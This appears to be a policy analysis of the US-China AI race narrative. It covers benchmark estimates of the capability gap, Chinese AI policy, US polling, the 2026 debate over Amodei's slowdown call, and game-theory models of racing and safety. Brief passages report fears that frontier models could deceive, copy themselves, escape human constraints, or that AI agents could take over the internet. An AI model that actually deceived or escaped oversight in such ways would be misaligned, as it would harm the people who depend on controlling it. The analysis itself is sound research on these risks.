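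The paper relies mainly on Stanford's AI Index to assess whether a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, published research and models, and researchers who take their know-how to new jobs.

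These numbers show that Chinese developers caught up quickly on common tests, but they are weaker evidence about the abilities that matter for security. Votes on Chatbot Arena reflect which answers people like, and two models that both get nearly full marks on a test will have similar scores even if their abilities differ.

Abiri's opponents could also argue that if America is only months ahead, a rule that delays it by months could put it behind. But if catching up is that easy, America would soon draw level again, so a short lag would matter as little as a short lead. An intelligence explosion would be the exception, because it would widen the gap. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's expectations can therefore accept every figure in the paper and still want to race.

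The argument that rules barely slow companies down relies heavily on analogy. Abiri says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" rather than killing the car industry, and that clear rules keep companies from being paralysed by uncertainty about their liability. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. One review cited in the paper found generally small effects on competitiveness. AI rules vary too much for a general answer. Publishing a safety policy takes some staff time, whereas waiting for a licence before each release could take months. A rule against deploying systems that a company cannot control can only work if it sometimes slows the company down.

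Abiri's best argument is that deregulation would make America less secure. AI would be easier to misuse for cyberattacks and propaganda in the near term and for biological weapons later, and companies could eventually deploy AGI that nobody can control. If rivals obtain the same capabilities within months, the danger will outlast America's advantage. The argument is most convincing for loss of control, which would harm Americans regardless of who won the race. It is less convincing for misuse, because an American law does not cover a Chinese open-weight model that a criminal can download.

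The word "mutually" in the title is harder to justify. Abiri shows that China relaxed its draft rules for generative AI in July 2023 by dropping a licence requirement for all services, but kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and the demand that output reflect "core socialist values". Abiri also says China's deregulation has been narrower. China has thus loosened its rules under competitive pressure, but has not done what American lobbyists ask Washington to do.

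The paper refutes the blanket doctrine, since nobody has shown that every month of speed is worth any risk. But most lobbyists oppose only a particular bill, which can be badly written. To answer them, a legislator would need an estimate of what the bill would cost and what harm it would prevent.

### Sincerity and self-interest

The people who make the China argument profit from it, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Transformer, which documents the profits in detail, acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund looks like a conflict of interest, but someone who sincerely expected a trillion-dollar build-out would also invest in it. The profits are a reason to ask for evidence, just as a drug company's financial interest is a reason to ask for its trial data.

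Critics of the narrative also have interests and funders. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same foundation also funded work on the other side of the question, at RAND and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank. The article credits both with shaping Biden's policy of holding China back.

The same accusation can be made against people who want to slow AI down. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks said that it smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wanted rules to hold back newer rivals. He added that AI companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Both motives are plausible, but neither is evidence of whether AI is becoming dangerous.

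Self-interest matters when outsiders cannot check a claim. Altman was asking for money when he said there was a secret "AGI Manhattan Project", so officials had good reason to discount the claim until they saw evidence. Anyone can check whether Chinese models score nearly as well as American ones, so it matters much less who makes that claim.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans care less about the race with China than the people who speak on their behalf do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 percent of adults said AI is developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control,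 and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

In a June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats consider it important for the United States to be the leader in AI, compared with 43 percent of all adults. Three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many were unsure.

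Poll results on AI depend on whether the question includes a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's talk of a race for dominance. But people can rate leadership as important without giving anything up for it, and when pollsters ask them to choose between speed and safety, most choose safety. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. Gallup ran the survey with Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which probably did not want this result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* puts support for mandatory standards at 78 percent, against 8 percent for no regulation, although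 the institute campaigns on AI safety and wrote the questions.

Slower development is a milder consequence of AI safety measures than losing to China, and support for safety shrinks when a poll question mentions China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to slow down if America might fall behind. In an April survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority still chose stricter rules at the risk of losing the lead.

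An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that the China argument increased support for rapid AI development, but not to a majority. The poll asked the same people twice. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent, while 50 percent still wanted limits.

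### Trump and the call to slow down

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He asked AI companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, democratic governments to coordinate safety standards, and the US government to negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. Altman agreed, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", in sharp contrast to OpenAI's submission eighteen months earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also expressed support.

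Trump rejected the idea within two days. He called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. The line "Whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), summarises the race narrative.

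Trump also said that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration did use some regulatory power in June, when it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, for fear that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. But it had to rely on export control law, because no federal law deals specifically with AI safety. The ban also held back a leading American developer, the kind of restraint that Trump says benefits China.

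Sacks's objection is strongest against slowing down without any assurance that rivals will do the same, because China would gain ground if only American companies slowed down. It is much weaker against a joint slowdown, which was Amodei's eventual aim, although his plan allowed the democracies to start first. Oddly, Sacks himself endorsed unilateral restraint when he told companies that were frightened by their own models to slow down by themselves and stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission.

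Chinese state media called the proposed AI slowdown an American strategy of containment, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Influential voices in each country therefore said that a slowdown would favour the other. State media have their own reasons to criticise American ideas, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately thought, but it does count against the claim that China was happy with the proposal.

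Trump repeated his position on 21 September, three days before he received Xi at the White House, promising more "super intelligence". That month he also dismissed guardrails as something only China would welcome. But on 20 November, the day after he and Xi met in Shenzhen, he said that the technology "may be too super" and that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026). Trump gave few details, and the Chinese record of the meeting added little.

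## What China is pursuing and how far behind it is

The race narrative holds only if China both wants AGI and is close to building it. Either could be true without the other. Chinese companies could get within months of AGI while their government cared mainly about factories, or the government could be determined to have AGI but lack the chips for it.

### What the policy documents cover

The AI+ Initiative is the Chinese government's most comprehensive AI strategy, and Transformer points out that its text never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ plan, it aims to spread a technology through existing industries. Its most urgent purposes are growing the economy and easing demographic problems. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that China's national AI programmes cover manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery,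 research, education and government services. He said that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is a better test of Beijing's interest in AGI than a plan about adoption, which might leave out AGI because AGI is a different subject. The Five-Year Plan sets national priorities, and in it Beijing promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Planners who expected AGI to decide the balance of power would probably have chosen a firmer verb than "explore", if they were willing to be open about it. Still, the line is some evidence that Beijing is interested in AGI.

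The line is also hard to translate because the term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or just "general-purpose AI". Translating it as "AGI" may turn a remark about versatile software into one about the goal of a race, and the opposite mistake is also possible. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, started their search for Chinese statements about extreme risks with this term, which led them to others such as "existential risk". Some Chinese writers clearly mean AGI in the strong sense. Readers have to judge from the context, and half a sentence in a five-year plan provides very little of it.

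In an article for the *People's Daily*, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. All three technologies spread between countries, though Britain benefited greatly from having steam engines first.

Chinese regulators are much more exact about what a model may tell its users than about how powerful it may become. In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, issued security requirements for generative AI. Providers must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The main risks the committee lists include content that violates core socialist values, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The committee also tells providers to "treat with caution" any model that can deceive people, copy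 itself or modify itself, but gives no test or threshold. This clause shows that officials had loss of control in mind by 2024, but it is poor evidence that they would stop a company from building AGI and no evidence that they wanted a company to build it.

The government has been preparing a general AI law since mid-2023, and a 2024 resolution by the party leadership proposed an "AI security oversight system", according to The Wire China. China had still not passed the law when its planning commission announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could cover how a company trains a dangerous model as well as the answers the finished product gives.

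The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The idea was not new in China. Wasil and Durgin quote computer scientists at Peking University who thought the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic".

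The essay supports opposite predictions about what China will do, and an essay in a party journal is not a policy. An official who agrees with it has a reason to want limits on everyone's AI, but also a reason not to let the Americans be the only ones with advanced AI.

### What the companies want and can afford

Several Chinese executives are less cautious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* names Alibaba alongside Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. So Gul's contrast between American companies that pursue AGI and Chinese ones that pursue practical uses is too simple.

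Chinese researchers also define AGI in more varied ways than people in Silicon Valley, where most expect to reach it by training language models with ever more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that this will work. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, some of the robotics that American observers classify as "adoption" is also work towards AGI.

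AI companies have far more funding in the United States than in China. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion across all its funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the latest AI Index (Caixin Global, 2026), up from $109 billion in 2024. Private investment figures exclude government money, which matters more in China, so they probably exaggerate the difference.

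Leading Chinese AI companies also have less computing power than their American rivals. An estimate in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok 4 in 2025 and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or one thirty-third as many, to train Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI labels both figures speculative.

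Chinese companies could be serious about AGI despite these numbers, because a company that badly wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would have the same accounts. Chan attributes the Chinese emphasis on efficiency and adoption to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's preferences. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly argues that betting everything on scale would make little sense with fewer chips and less capital. There is also some direct evidence that limited access to computing holds companies back. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

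### Ó hÉigeartaigh's case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two Cambridge researchers who warned about race rhetoric in 2018, now argues that the race to superintelligence is largely an American construction, and has called it "the most dangerous fiction". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence about China in a 2025 article for The Wire China.

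According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and they see present methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough to reach it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. The government has promoted the adoption of AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. Sheehan adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require.

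Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify their speed. He considers the claim that China is already in this race a fiction, though he expects ordinary rivalry between the two countries to continue. He accepts that winning might matter, because he thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

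The two articles offer less independent support for this view than they may appear to, because Transformer's history of the narrative draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Chan provides stronger support because he reached the same conclusion about Chinese policymakers in testimony that also stressed China's ambitions. Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though "yet" is an important qualification.

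### The replies

The best reply is that the lack of a Manhattan Project is an unfair test of whether China is racing, because American companies reached the frontier without one. The same test would have shown that the United States was not racing in 2023, when OpenAI and Google plainly were. Chinese AGI could likewise come from a company whose founder wants to build it, whatever is in the five-year plan. The weakness of this reply is that OpenAI could do without the state because investors gave it billions, and no Chinese start-up has comparable funding.

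State support could make up part of the difference. Chan describes a "full-stack" approach, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and the government plans to increase the supply of compute and data to companies of all sizes. Much of this would be equally useful for adoption and for AGI. A data centre that runs hospital software one year can train a larger model the next, so Beijing can build for adoption now and decide to pursue AGI later. China's potential capabilities in 2028 may therefore matter more to American planners than its leaders' intentions in 2026.

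As Chan told the committee, China's military and security agencies have also long wanted AI for both defence and attack. This is a sound reason for the US government to care about Chinese capability, but it differs from the reason in the race narrative, because an army can want better drones and cyberweapons without expecting AI to end the contest between the two countries.

Public documents cannot rule out a secret Chinese race to build AGI, since a government would be unlikely to disclose one in a five-year plan. Physical evidence would be harder to hide. A secret frontier project would need large numbers of advanced chips, which China's leading companies are already short of, and researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence. Claims about such projects can also circulate for years without evidence, as Sam Altman's 2017 story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" did.

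The last reply is that China was not racing but may start. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay did much to spread the race narrative, wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilises. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears the same thing and thinks that talk of a race could cause it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A Chinese official who reads this, and who cannot buy American chips, may well conclude that the Americans know something China does not and that China should hurry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race leads each government to interpret the other's defensive measures as offensive, in a self-reinforcing cycle.

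So hawks and critics can agree about the danger and still disagree about who would be to blame for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence can also go out of date, and his article with Loke predates the *Qiushi* essay by more than a year. If Chinese leaders now take an intelligence explosion seriously, the argument that they do not expect AGI soon is weaker, even though nobody has yet seen them pool compute or merge their laboratories.

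### Estimates of the gap

Most estimates of the capability gap come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Epoch AI combines results from dozens of them into a single index, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. A Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and the date an American model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 with a score of 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached about that level at the end of March, so DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind. DeepSeek's score is uncertain, with a range of 141 to 147, so the lag could be anywhere from about seven months to nearly a year.

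By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months, and the leading model was always American.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its own tests. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, was about eight months behind. Its method comes from exam research, where a statistician has to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

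P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of succeeding on a typical task.

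DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The scores on individual benchmarks help to explain the difference.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
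| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models are close on the first three tests, which are well known, but far apart on the last two, which CAISI developed. PortBench has never been public. Developers can tune a model for a well-known test, and the test's questions can leak into training data.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" in a statement published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. This is a reason to treat CAISI's findings with care, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Its eight-month estimate is also close to Epoch AI's average.

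Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Until that week, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports. Kimi K3 beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models then available in a test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce published an article headlined *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

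A week later, the American and British governments' testers published a much less flattering result for Kimi K3. They asked models to write working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The British institute had earlier estimated that leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, as Clark reports in *Import AI 465* (2026).

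### Why the estimates disagree

How close Kimi K3 comes to the leading US models depends heavily on the choice of test. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. One could reasonably say that China had caught up in building websites, but not in the capabilities that matter for cyberattacks.

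Percentage estimates of the gap add to the confusion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the gap at 2.7 percent in April 2026 and describes it as closed "almost completely". *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 percent for June, a "record-low", down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent and called that the lowest on record. These figures cannot all belong to one series, since April's is below both of the later records. A percentage gap on one set of tests is almost no guide to the gap on another, and neither measures how far behind China is in time.

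By 8 December the gap between the best American and Chinese models had grown to 18 points, from four in January, at least on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and ranked twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 led it by 18 points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60 percent of the weight to questions that are not public and 55 percent to complex tasks that a model must carry out as an agent. Both changes hurt Chinese models. But some of the widening looks real. Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. American chip rules and blocks on copying had also delayed Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown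 slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can use, and companies often have better ones that they have not released. An online comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimates the true gap at about six months. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which suggests a gap of under two months. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. The six-month figure is a guess about what happens inside two companies, but the true gap is larger than released models suggest whenever American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones. This difference matters most to people who fear an intelligence explosion, because a company can use an unreleased model for research,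 whereas adoption depends only on released models.

Some Chinese capability also comes from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes growing use of the method among Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder argues that the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi fit the accusation. American companies try to block answers that would help with hacking, which could have left Moonshot little to copy. But the results would fit equally well if Moonshot had put more effort into coding for websites.

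### From points to months

A gap in points becomes a gap in time only through the speed of progress:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

On a hypothetical index, the best American models gain 15 points a year and the best Chinese model is five points behind, a lag of four months at the American pace. If AI tools double that pace to 30 points a year and the gap stays at five points, the lag falls to two months. If Chinese developers instead stay four months behind, the gap doubles to ten points. If they continue to gain 15 points a year, the gap grows from five points to 20 after a year, a lag of eight months.

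The leading models may already be improving faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that, since January, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. Epoch AI had measured frontier progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. Either the leaders had sped up, or they were advancing in large jumps rather than at a steady rate. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent, which is one reason to expect the leaders to speed up further.

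The number of months China is behind is also different from the number it would need to catch up, which depends on how fast its models improve. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate China's homegrown capability from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. Suppose that in the invented example Chinese models are five points behind and gain 15 points a year, ten of them from distillation. If American progress stopped, Chinese developers could catch up in about four months by continuing to copy. After that they would have nothing left to copy and would advance at five points a year. If American companies managed to block distillation before progress stopped, closing the gap would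 take a year.

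## Models of how a race affects safety

A developer with an eight-month lead over its nearest rival can spend some of that time testing its AI systems, but one with a two-week lead could be overtaken while running the same tests. Several researchers have modelled this trade-off using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models are simple enough to work through by hand, and in them the case for or against racing to superintelligence depends on a few numbers that nobody has measured.

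### A race between two developers

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

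Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It compares two options:

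- Overtaking is worth about s − Δ, the chance that its own hurried AI works.
- Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success.

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

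In the paper's model, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. The follower takes no precautions, and the leader stays just ahead of it. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.4. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team could do better by changing only its own choice.

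The formula states precisely the common claim that a larger lead permits more safety. In the formula, reducing enmity works just as well as increasing the lead. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's, because the follower decides whether to gamble. If an American company is ahead, its safety depends on how much its Chinese rival would mind an American success, and not on American feelings about China.

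The formula measures the lead in units of safety. A lead of 0.2 means that the leader could have a safety level 0.2 higher than its rival's and still draw level. Nobody knows how to convert the eight months that CAISI measured in May 2026 into this unit, so the 80 percent is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer or more dangerous.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

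To study larger fields, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides who wins. If it is small, a team can easily overtake by cutting precautions, and the risk is higher. They then vary what the teams know. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
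|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Surprisingly, more information can also make it more dangerous. Two teams that don't know each other's capability or their own both choose complete safety here, since a small cut in precautions would rarely change who wins. Once they learn the capabilities, teams that are close start cutting precautions. A team that is far ahead can't offset the added risk by becoming safer, because it was already completely safe.

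There are exceptions. When µ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

The information in this model is about capability, such as an estimate of how far behind DeepSeek is, so the model does not justify secrecy between Washington and Beijing about everything. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise to be careful could have the opposite effect, and the model contains no promises. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

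The result about extra teams matters more for US-China rivalry. When several teams compete, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. The three leading companies are all American, so the runner-up is probably American. In that case, pushing Chinese companies further back would not make the leader safer.

A defender of the race narrative could answer that Chinese companies are more hostile than American ones. The model can accommodate this if each rival has its own enmity, and the rival with the smallest Δ/e then limits the leader's safety level. An American rival that is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.5. A Chinese rival that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 would allow only 0.3, so the more distant rival would set the limit. Whether a larger lead over China increases safety therefore depends on the enmity between American companies.

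### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Those teams choose how careful to be in a race that has already begun. Governments also have to decide whether to race at all, and people who think a race is unavoidable usually describe this choice as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The main alternative model is the stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this model, each player prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will.

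A single number can separate the two games:

| Outcome for one country | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the other country races. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4(1 − p), or 4 − 4p, on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, so holding back is better when p is below one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is still worth 4 − 4p but racing is worth 5 − 3p, so racing is better whatever p is, even if the other country is certain to hold back.

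Much therefore depends on whether racing while the other country holds back is better than mutual restraint. People who expect the first superintelligence to be both controllable and decisive will say it is, but those who expect a hurried superintelligence to escape control will say it is worse, even for the country that built it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racer 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race would increase the risk of nuclear war and leave less time for safety research, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because getting to AGI first might not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

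This is true only in the strict sense. With their revised numbers, racing and restraint are equally good if the other country holds back, but racing is still better, by 1 to 0, if the other country races. A government that saw even a small chance that its rival would race would therefore race too.

They argue more convincingly that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose there were a 90 percent chance that China would race if America raced, but only a 20 percent chance if America held back. Even with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, holding back would then be worth 3.2 to America and racing only 2.3. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows how much the usual argument for racing depends on treating the rival's choice as fixed. The advantage of restraint disappears if Beijing cannot tell what Washington is doing or has already decided what to do.

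### When losing control is worse than losing

In the 2013 model, no outcome is worse than a disaster, but a rival's victory is equally bad when enmity is 1. Many people would consider extinction much worse than living under a foreign power's dominance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate number, C, for how bad losing control would be. In its model, two states each either pause or race, and if a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent risk of disaster. In the winner-takes-all version, victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a disaster −C.

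If the two states are evenly matched and fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, so they can sustain a mutual pause if they trust each other. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

In the same version of the model, a state that is ahead by 0.2 will pause against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4. But the follower will not join the pause until C passes 3.6, because a careful leader gives it a chance to overtake. Between these values the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A larger lead can therefore make the leader more cautious but the follower less willing to agree to a pause. This is a problem for the strategy of building a large American lead before negotiating.

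Reducing what the winner gains helps in both models. If the loss from a safe defeat falls to 70 percent of its previous level, the point at which two equal states can sustain a pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND proposal, recommends greater resilience over an all-out race driven by fear of a lasting first-mover advantage. This would work in roughly the same way, because a country that expected to survive losing the race would have less reason to take risks to win it.

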